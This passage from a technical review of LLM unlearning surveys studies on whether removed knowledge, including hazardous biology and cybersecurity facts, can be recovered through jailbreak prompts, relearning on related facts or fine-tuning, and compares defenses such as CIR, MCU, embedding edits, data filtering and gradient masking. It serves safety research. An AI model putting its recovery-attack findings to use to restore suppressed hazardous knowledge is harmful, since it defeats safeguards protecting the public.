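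How strongly the neurons fire gives firmer evidence of suppression. For ten concepts in LLaMA, the concept's neuron had an average activation of 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after preference training. When Hong, Yu and colleagues used one kind of automatically generated jailbreak prompt, the activations in the two unlearned models rose to 3.51 and 2.92, both above the original model's normal level. The neurons had kept their output vectors, and a different prompt could still make them fire. (Prompts in less common languages lowered the activations, so not every jailbreak works this way.)

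Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found something similar by tracking how much each word of a prompt influences the answer before and after unlearning. Emphasizing the keywords in the prompt could bring the knowledge back, except where unlearning had severely damaged the model's general performance.

### The relearning test

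All of these studies depend on looking in the right place. Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't require knowing where a fact is stored. It works as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, and split them at random into a training part $T$ and a held-out part $V$.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on $T$ only.
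4. Test it on $V$.

If the answers to $V$ come back, they must have been in the weights. The model after step 3 is a product of the unlearned weights, the facts in $T$ and chance, so it can't contain more information about the held-out answers $Y_V$ than those ingredients supply:

$$I(\text{retrained model};\, Y_V) \;\leq\; I(T;\, Y_V) + I(U(\theta);\, Y_V \mid T).$$

Deeb and Roger chose facts that are unrelated to each other, so learning when one event happened doesn't help you work out when another did. The first term on the right is therefore zero or close to it, and any real recovery must come from the second term, the information still in the weights $U(\theta)$ after unlearning.

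Earlier relearning experiments were harder to interpret. They typically counted how many steps or examples a model needed to regain the forgotten knowledge, and it isn't clear what number would show that the knowledge was gone. If the training examples overlap with the test questions, the model may also just be learning the answers again. Training on facts that are independent of the test questions removes this second problem, so the model can be trained much more.

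Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each set had five parts of 157 questions each, four for training and one for testing. The unlearning used plain statements and the retraining used multiple-choice questions, so the test went beyond the format of the unlearning data. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%.

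Their measure of recovery is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model, after training on } T}.$$

The original model also needs training on $T$, because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise accuracy by itself. For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

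The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model recovered to about 70%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the unlearned model would still have recovered most of the original's accuracy above chance, about 83%. The sampling error of about 5.5 percentage points in each accuracy would not change this conclusion.

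Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until the model had lost much of the knowledge it should have kept, with accuracy on the retain set down to 25%. The held-out dates still came back, which suggests that the retain loss was not what had kept the methods from removing them.

Unlearning may suppress all the forgotten facts through a single change. This would explain why training on one date restores another, since reversing the change for some facts reverses it for the rest. If unlearning had suppressed each fact separately, training on one date probably wouldn't restore another.

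Deeb and Roger checked whether hiding facts more selectively would make the test fail. They taught a model random birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then froze the first half and trained the model to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. The unlearned birthdays were still in the first half, because unlearning had not changed those layers. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, against 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

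### Why recently learned facts give flattering results

The results were different when the model learned the facts in a late fine-tuning stage and Deeb and Roger unlearned them without freezing any layers. For random birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods left little that the test could find.

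Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. The associative-memory account suggests an explanation, though it is untested. A fact from one short burst of training is a recent addition to the weights, probably keyed to the few phrasings used in that training, and nothing learned later depends on it. Gradient ascent on similar text can therefore nearly subtract it. A fact from pretraining may have many keys, and its contribution to the weights is mixed up with what the model learned afterwards.

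In the frozen-layer experiment, the test recovered late-learned facts well when they were certainly still present. This shows that the low rates are not due to a general failure of the test on such facts.

In TOFU, the model learns about all the invented authors by fine-tuning shortly before it unlearns some of them, so NPO's good results there may be weak evidence about removing hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained facts for this reason, though their own evidence about fine-tuned facts comes from a single dataset.

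### Common facts are harder to unlearn

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tests whether the number of times a model saw a fact during pretraining affects how well the model can be made to forget it.

Krishnan and colleagues first trained small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models also learned to answer questions about the people. The researchers then used only questions and answers to make the models unlearn details such as a person's employer, and tested them both by asking the questions and by having them complete a sentence from the biography.

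When tested with questions, the models seemed to have forgotten frequent and rare facts equally, and the smallest model's accuracy fell below 20% for both. On completions, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for frequent facts than for rare ones, a difference that testing only with questions would have missed. When the models were instead trained to reply "I don't know", completion accuracy never fell below 98% for either group, so this training stopped them from giving the facts in answer to questions but barely affected their ability to complete statements of those facts.

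The gap between the two tests widened as models grew, because larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of the biographies. This trend is discouraging for removing knowledge by fine-tuning, although the range of model sizes is tiny by current standards.

Because the details were random, frequent facts were no easier to guess than rare ones, so repetition itself must have made the frequent facts harder to unlearn. This would happen in an associative memory if each exposure strengthens the association or adds another key. A stronger association needs a larger subtraction, and unlearning a fact through one key may not remove its associations with other keys.

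Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often each country appeared near its capital, and each book near its author, and compared groups of facts whose typical counts differed at least a hundredfold. In the tests with capitals, the model forgot the rare facts faster and more thoroughly. Real facts that appear often also tend to be easier to infer from other knowledge, so this result isolates the effect of frequency less well than the one with invented people.

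For hazardous knowledge, the effect could help developers, because specialist details are presumably rare in ordinary web text, while the general science they rest on is common.

### Connected facts and what leaks

A fact's connections to other facts might matter as well as its frequency. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built a network of characters and places from the Harry Potter books and another of US senators from Wikipedia, linking names that occur together. They then scored each prompt by the names it contains:

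$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the name $n$ appears in the prompt, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is its distance in the network from the nearest central figure. A prompt scores highly if it mentions many names close to the center.

They tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts got more correct answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Two unlearning methods changed this in opposite ways:

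- The first trains the model to continue the forgotten text with generic alternatives. The correlation weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 but stayed positive, so well-connected prompts were still the most likely to leak.
- The second combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. The correlation became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

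Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that well-connected facts share more weights with other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on any of those other facts damages the well-connected ones too. The interference formula for associative memory predicts the same effect, because each step on one fact shifts another fact's scores in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' keys.

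To test whether the relationship is causal, they reworded prompts to mention more or fewer names while asking the same question. Raising the score of low-scoring prompts increased correct answers from 11% to 69% under the first method and reduced them from 13% to 4% under the second. But this changes the prompt, not how the fact is connected inside the model. More names also provide more clues, which could explain the rise under the first method but not the fall under the second.

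Other results in the same study don't fit the reversal. Prompts phrased as requests from an authority had the highest scores on average, so under gradient ascent they should have produced fewer correct answers than plain questions. They produced more in all eight cases, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The correlations after unlearning are also weak, accounting for about 2% to 11% of the variation in whether a prompt leaks. The connections probably matter, and their effect probably depends on the type of unlearning, but a developer couldn't rely on this score to identify the facts that will survive.

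Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent comes closer to genuine erasure because it disrupts the pathway to a fact, but they tested the model only by prompting it. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, a closely related method also lowered accuracy on pretrained facts, and retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

### When nothing comes back

The relearning test gives much stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Even a success needs careful interpretation, because higher accuracy doesn't always mean recovered knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised WMDP scores for models treated with five of six unlearning methods. Mathematics problems can't teach hazardous biology, so this looks like suppressed knowledge returning. But for one method, MMLU accuracy also rose, which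 suggests that the model had partly regained its general ability to answer questions. Judging by the reasoning behind them, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine, and the others came with contradictory arguments or broken text.

Those figures matter more for whether someone could use the recovered knowledge than for whether the weights contain it. If a model picks the right option far more often than a model without the knowledge could, it must be getting the information from somewhere, even if its explanation is poor.

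If retraining doesn't recover a fact, the fact could be gone, or the retraining may not have reached it. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might do nothing for the others. Trying too few training settings could also make knowledge appear to be gone. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model, but only after searching through many more settings than they used elsewhere.

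The best available check is to give the same training to a model that never learned the facts. This was easy for the random birthdays, where such a model reached at most 31.2% accuracy. An unlearned model that does no better passes this particular check. For hazardous knowledge from pretraining, the comparison requires a second model trained without that knowledge, which most developers don't have.

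## Unlearning aimed at the stored association

A developer can restrict training to chosen weights instead of relying on the loss to reach the stored fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that this removes the fact more deeply, provided the chosen weights are in the layers that look it up.

### Training only the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues studied the same athletes and sports as the Google DeepMind study, but in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so they took the MLPs in that range to be the lookup layers.

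The facts in CounterFact have too many different answers for such a probe, so there they worked backwards from the output. They first found the components that extract the fact, which are the attention heads and MLPs that directly raise the right answer's final score relative to a wrong one's. They then found the MLPs that affect this difference in scores through the extracting components, and took these to be the lookup layers.

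Causal tracing can't distinguish a component that supplies an answer from one that only passes it along. On CounterFact, a fast approximation of causal tracing selected 60% of the weights in the extracting MLPs but 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing itself selected 30% and 36%, respectively. Guo and colleagues expected that training the extracting components would leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model could still reach it by another route.

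In one experiment, models were trained to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport on the prompt used in training and on multiple-choice questions.

| Components trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
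| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

The result is weaker than it looks, because a model can do well by never choosing basketball. Basketball is the answer for all the forgotten facts, and no athlete in the retain set plays it. Guessing among the four sports would score 25%, so the model's 11% suggests that it avoids the right answer.

A second experiment rules out that shortcut. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes at random from all three sports and trained the models to assign each one a wrong sport. On the prompt used in training, the choice of components to train made little difference. This agrees with the finding by Hase and colleagues that localization is a poor predictor of whether an edit will succeed. But only the edits to lookup layers carried over substantially to multiple-choice questions.

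Guo and colleagues then ran a relearning test, retraining the models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of what they had lost, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Probes could also still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with causal tracing.

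These results are stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. When Guo and colleagues trained all the components, all the MLPs or a random selection, the models resisted relearning almost as well as when they trained the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, whichever components were trained, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods there.

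The 20% figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of removal. A model with no information about an athlete would pick the correct one of three sports a third of the time. The edited models may score lower because they still give the sport that the edit trained them to give. If all three sports were equally likely at first, identifying the correct one takes about 1.58 bits of information. Anyone who knows that an athlete was edited can rule out the sport the model now gives, which leaves two options, or one bit. Even a perfect edit of this kind therefore reveals about 0.58 bits per athlete.

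### Components that move during training

Localization describes a model before unlearning, and training may change which components matter. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked this in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B by searching for each task's circuit at intervals during fine-tuning. A circuit here is a small set of weight matrices and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on a task. The circuits changed even for tasks the models already did well, and the attention parts changed much more than the MLP parts.

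For arithmetic, training only the components identified at the start worked no better than training the same number of random ones. Localization helped a little in unlearning the biology questions in WMDP. Accuracy on those questions fell to 26.4% when Chen and colleagues trained the identified components, 28.4% when they trained random ones and 31.5% when they trained without restriction. Accuracy on a set of general science questions was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, respectively.

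Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to the MLPs. Factual knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, which change slowly, so an old map of them stays roughly correct. This is reassuring for the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues trained, which are all MLPs. But later fine-tuning can also change components that unlearning left alone, so someone who retrains the model can recover the fact through whichever components make that easiest.

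### Knowledge in the token embeddings

A map that covers only MLPs also omits the token embeddings, the vectors the computation starts from. In the athlete study, probes on these vectors alone predicted the right sport about half the time. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that unlearning fails partly because most methods leave embeddings unchanged.

Their method, EMBER, takes the embeddings of tokens from texts about a concept and from ordinary text, and breaks each one into a sum of features that small groups of tokens share. It picks out the features $F$ that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand" for Harry Potter, and subtracts them:

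$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $z_i$ is a feature and $y_{i,t}$ is the amount of that feature in the embedding. The edit affects at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Setting $\delta$ to 1 subtracts exactly the amount the method found, but larger values often worked better.

On 18 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EMBER alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 45.8%. Adding noise to the same embeddings left accuracy at 76.9%, so the choice of features matters. EMBER helped more when combined with methods that edit MLPs. Retraining on paragraphs about the concept brought accuracy back to between 70% and 76% for earlier methods, but only to 35% for EMBER combined with an MLP edit built on a similar factorization.

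The results show that embeddings matter for relearning, but not what the embeddings hold. A word's embedding helps form the key for every fact the model stores about that word, so editing the embedding of "Hogwarts" may only corrupt the key, as RMU does. Suslik and colleagues could test this by putting the original embeddings back into an edited model. If its answers returned, the edit had only hidden the facts.

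### What related facts have in common

Even a developer who knows the right layer can change it in the wrong direction. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning mostly damages what a fact shares with many others, and that this is why training on a few of the unlearned facts brings back the rest.

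As in the single-matrix memory, training on one fact changes a weight matrix by roughly an outer product, here of the incoming activations and the gradient at the matrix's output, which shows how the output should change. The changes for two facts are therefore similar if both their activations and their gradients are similar:

$$\cos(\Delta W_i, \Delta W_j) = \cos(\text{activations}_i, \text{activations}_j) \times \cos(\text{gradients}_i, \text{gradients}_j).$$

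Sondej and Yang measured this similarity in Llama-3.2-1B. Unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as it affected the original sentence. Similarities of about 0.92 in both the activations and the gradients would produce that figure. The effect on translations of the France sentence was 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. The update therefore affected a different fact in similar words about 20 times as strongly as it affected the intended fact in Portuguese.

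A linear memory shows why this makes unlearning easy to reverse. Suppose it holds 100 capitals, and that each key and value has a part shared with all the others and a part of its own:

$$k_i = u + r_i, \qquad v_i = s + t_i.$$

The fact's outer product then has four pieces:

$$v_i k_i^\top = s u^\top + s r_i^\top + t_i u^\top + t_i r_i^\top.$$

Loosely, the first piece encodes that countries have capitals, the second that France has one, and the third that Paris is one. Only the fourth piece links France to Paris.

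Suppose every key and value has length one, the shared parts make up 90% of each squared length, and all the other parts are at right angles to one another. Subtracting a small amount $\eta$ of one fact's outer product lowers that fact's score by $\eta$ and every other fact's score by $0.81\eta$. If unlearning does this for all 100 facts, each score falls by about $81.2\eta$. The shared piece accounts for $81\eta$ of that, because all 100 updates contain it.

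Retraining the memory on 80 of the facts adds back some of the shared piece with each fact. With steps of the same size, this raises the scores of the other 20 by $64.8\eta$, or about 80% of what they had lost, and a little more training restores the rest. The unlearning and retraining barely change the links between those 20 countries and their capitals.

In this memory, the shared piece raises the scores of all capitals together. Subtracting it can push "Paris" below words that aren't capitals but doesn't change the order among capitals. That would fit another result from Sondej and Yang. When they trained on a model's final outputs, the model stopped producing hazardous answers but could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions.

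### Collapsing the shared directions

Their remedy, CIR, filters each update before applying it. It computes the average of the activations and gradients over the whole forget set, along with the directions in which they vary most, and removes these from each fact's activations and gradients. What remains should be specific to that fact. In the memory of capitals, a perfect filter would remove $u$ and $s$ and leave an update along $t_i r_i^\top$, the link between France and Paris. The update would leave the other facts intact, and retraining on them would not restore the link. ROME's correction for common keys is similar but applies only to keys.

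Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a loss they call MLP breaking, which penalizes an MLP's output on hazardous text for pointing in its original direction. On the biology questions in WMDP, they report that the drop in accuracy that survived relearning was 80 times as large as with the best earlier method they tested. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the earlier method's lasting drop was at most about 1.25 points. The high ratio therefore reflects that method's poor result more than the completeness of the new method's removal.

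Across 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang also noticed that whatever a model forgot before its retain-set loss had risen by 0.1% mostly stayed forgotten after retraining, while whatever it forgot later tended to come back. This could explain the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found, since they allowed far more damage in their experiments. But Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models and datasets.

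No one has shown that the method can cover a whole field. The main comparisons used 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, with a few short sentences written for each. Sondej and Yang estimate that a full safety application would need orders of magnitude more facts, and note that existing collections of hazardous text are mostly harmless material.

### Directions that recover slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which of the changes made by unlearning are reversed by relearning. They split the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The first few accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much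 less of the change in the minor components.

Their theory predicts the share of the change that relearning reverses in component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\, \sigma_k^2\, T).$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%. The derivation strongly simplifies a real transformer by assuming that the weights stay close to their starting point and that a training step moves the activations about equally easily in every direction.

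Taken literally, the formula means that the minor component's recovery is only delayed, and that it would also recover 95% with 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore also argue that minor components hold details specific to single examples. Training on other examples pushes these components in unrelated directions, and the pushes largely cancel. The same is true of the memory of capitals, where no amount of training on other countries restores the piece that links France to Paris.

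Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. CIR filters the updates instead, so a developer can use both. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, measured as the average probability that the model gives to the right option. The original model scores 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
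|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

RMU alone lost nearly all its effect. The last combination kept most of its effect and scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model. MCU did little by itself, and CIR accounts for much of the improvement. To isolate what MCU adds, Xiao and colleagues compared two models that had forgotten equally well, where both scored just under 24%. The model without MCU recovered to 38.9%, compared with 32.6% for the model with it.

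The last row is the best result in their main comparison, but replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimization gave a better one, 28.5% after relearning. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. MCU did better on the biology questions and historical dates, so it seems more dependable overall.

### What resistance to relearning proves

This much resistance is an improvement over the methods Deeb and Roger tested. The combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU also resisted recovery when Xiao and colleagues trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%, whereas a model unlearned with gradient ascent returned to 58.6%.

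It's less clear whether 31.6% is close to the score of a model that never learned the material, since some WMDP questions are easy to guess. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where relearning improved performance, compared with 14% of the rest. The held-out part contains only about 40 questions, so a difference of a few points between methods may be due to chance.

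A successful defense against relearning doesn't show that the information is gone from the weights, either. In the memory of capitals, subtracting $t_i r_i^\top$ exactly once leaves "Paris" tied with the other capitals at France's key. The weights still record that France has a capital and that Paris is a capital, so if the other 99 links are intact, anyone who can read the weights can match the two by elimination. If training subtracts the term more than once, "Paris" falls below every other capital, which reveals the answer directly. Nothing in the MLP-breaking loss makes training stop at the right amount.

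A relearning test that uses other countries would miss both kinds of trace. It measures one way of getting knowledge back, the one that MCU and CIR are designed to resist. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other ways, including jailbreaks and rounding the weights to fewer bits, need their own tests.

### Damage to close neighbors

A selective update also matters because unlearning can damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned models' predictions on each example with those of models retrained without the forget set. They found that collateral forgetting, their term for the damage beyond what retraining causes, concentrates on examples close to the forgotten ones.

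In linear regression, they prove that gradient ascent on an example $x_f$ adds an error to a retained example $x_q$ that grows with

$$(x_q \cdot x_f)^2.$$

The damage from blanking out a key in the linear memory grew with the same square. Image classifiers that had unlearned the digit 9 lost the most accuracy on the digits whose internal representations were most similar to those of 9.

Training on the retain set may hide this damage instead of repairing it. For one family of methods, in a simplified setting, Dolgova and Stich prove that training on all the retained examples can restore correct predictions on those examples but not on nearby inputs. A model could then answer every virology question in its retain set correctly and still do badly on similar questions outside it.

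Part of the problem is that unlearning often trains a model towards random labels, which a model retrained without the forget set would not produce. Dolgova and Stich instead train a small model on the retained examples nearest to the forget set and use its predictions as the targets. In tests on images, this brought the unlearned model much closer to a retrained one.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same pattern in language models, where answers to retained questions changed more when the questions were closer to the forget set. To reduce this effect, they train more often on the closest retained questions. In two versions of their method on Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised the score for neighboring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 and from 65.3 to 71.1, and forgetting barely changed. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the loss remained.

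Hazardous knowledge has many legitimate neighbors. To protect them, a developer needs to know which are at risk, and the distances Xu and colleagues use are at least a practical way to find them.

### Washing out facts in bulk

*Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to delete facts by treating an MLP as an associative memory. Its forget set contains 332,036 facts from Wikipedia. Like ROME, the method treats a weight matrix $W$ as the best fit to a set of stored keys $K$ and values $V$. The natural way to delete some of the facts is to leave them out and recompute the fit.

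If $K_w$ and $V_w$ hold the keys and values to be deleted, and $C = KK^\top$, the new fit is

$$W' = W - (V_w - W K_w)\, K_w^\top \left(C - K_w K_w^\top\right)^{-1},$$

provided the inverse exists. This would be an exact deletion, but it requires the values that training originally tried to store, and nobody has those. Using the values that the layer currently returns doesn't help. In that case $V_w = W K_w$, so the correction is zero and the formula changes nothing.

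Wang and colleagues therefore solve a different problem. They look for the change $\Delta$ that disrupts the layer's output most at the keys to be deleted, with a limit $\beta$ on how much it disrupts the layer overall:

$$\text{maximize } \lVert \Delta K_w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2} \leq \beta.$$

This objective rewards any large change, whether or not it removes the fact. Reversing the sign of $\Delta$ gives the same score, so a change that strengthened the unwanted associations would score as well as one that weakened them. In practice, the starting point probably determines which of these happens. Wang and colleagues start from a MEMIT edit that makes the model end its text where the answer should be, and then improve on it.

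The method reportedly makes the model forget more thoroughly than the alternatives do, while preserving reasoning reasonably well. The evidence for forgetting is that the model no longer completes prompts made from the facts. A large enough disruption of the output would have the same effect, even if the old values could still be recovered from the weights.

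## Training so that hazardous knowledge can be left out or taken out

A developer who still controls a model's training can leave hazardous text out of the data, or arrange the training so that what the model learns from that text collects in weights they can later discard. Both methods avoid having to search a finished model for facts to delete, and both aim to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the hazardous text.

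### Leaving the text out

If a model never sees a fact and can't infer it, training stores no association for it, so the developer doesn't have to locate one or work out its keys. Data filtering aims to do this by removing hazardous documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then judges the rest. In the last 50 billion tokens of training, the "weak" filter used this classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had caught, and it removed about 5% of documents. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier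 and removed everything the list caught, about 9% of documents in the same part of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training needed, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over 10,000 steps. By their measure, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. This text teaches the filtered models the hazardous material for the first time, so enough of it should overcome any safeguard. Still, the experiment includes models that had not previously been trained on the material, a comparison that most unlearning studies lack.

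The difference was clearer after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their scores on hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Such text contains little hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about hazardous biology to the training data. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing answers about biology. False documents might also teach a model to recognize the subjects they mention, which would give it keys for storing the true answers later.

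### The price of wrong labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier from the study above catches 98% of hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%. More than half of the documents it flags are therefore harmless, and it still misses 2% of the hazardous ones.

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and aimed to keep the rest of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered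 instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Token filtering was also harder to undo by fine-tuning than document filtering. To regain the unfiltered model's level in medicine, the largest model needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. So a filter that misses too much may be little harder to undo than unlearning.

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they added random errors, the initial errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less effect. A developer can compensate by removing more text, including much that is harmless. Larger models learned the permitted subjects fairly well from the remaining text, but every model lost some general ability.

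Filtered models could still recognize the subject removed from their training data. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones. Detecting a hazardous topic with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model has learned facts about it.

### Gradient routing and absorption

Instead of discarding hazardous text, a developer can choose where the model stores what it learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking some of the updates that each training example would normally make. In its simplest form, the update to a group of weights $\theta_r$ on example $z$ becomes

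$$\theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\, m_r(z)\, \nabla_{\theta_r} L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. The mask $m_r(z)$ is 1 if the example may change that group of weights and 0 if it may not. This is an attempt to meet the first condition for clean deletion, a known place, by design.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the stories that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the total. They added neurons to several layers and steered the updates from selected words in the forest stories towards these neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

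The filtered model best resisted retraining on 64 forest stories when every forest story was labeled. Routing beat filtering when some labels were missing, both before and after retraining, but routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text it routed. With complete labels, and after a correction for this damage, the routed model resisted retraining no better than the RMU model.

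Cloud and colleagues use the term "absorption" for the effect that helps when labels are missing. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen neurons. Those features also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error that would otherwise lead the model to learn the same features elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one component of the residual stream, and the words most closely aligned with that component came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

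Absorption makes sense in an associative memory because a training step changes each neuron's output vector in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. Suppose the removable neurons account for 80% of the squared activation for a hazardous key. A training step on an unlabelled fact with that key then stores 80% of the new association in those neurons and 20% in the rest. Deleting the removable neurons leaves the 20% in the weights, though it may be too weak to determine the model's output.

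In their largest language model, with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on hazardous biology text. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on web text, so the removal was selective but fairly weak.

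### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves some MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Are the removable weights active? | Does it update the removable weights? | Does it update the weights that stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
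| Labelled as unwanted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as wanted | No | No | Yes |

The last row trains the model to work without the removable weights, so that deleting them does little damage.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same loss on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking slowed training by the equivalent of losing about 5% of the computation.

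They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level:
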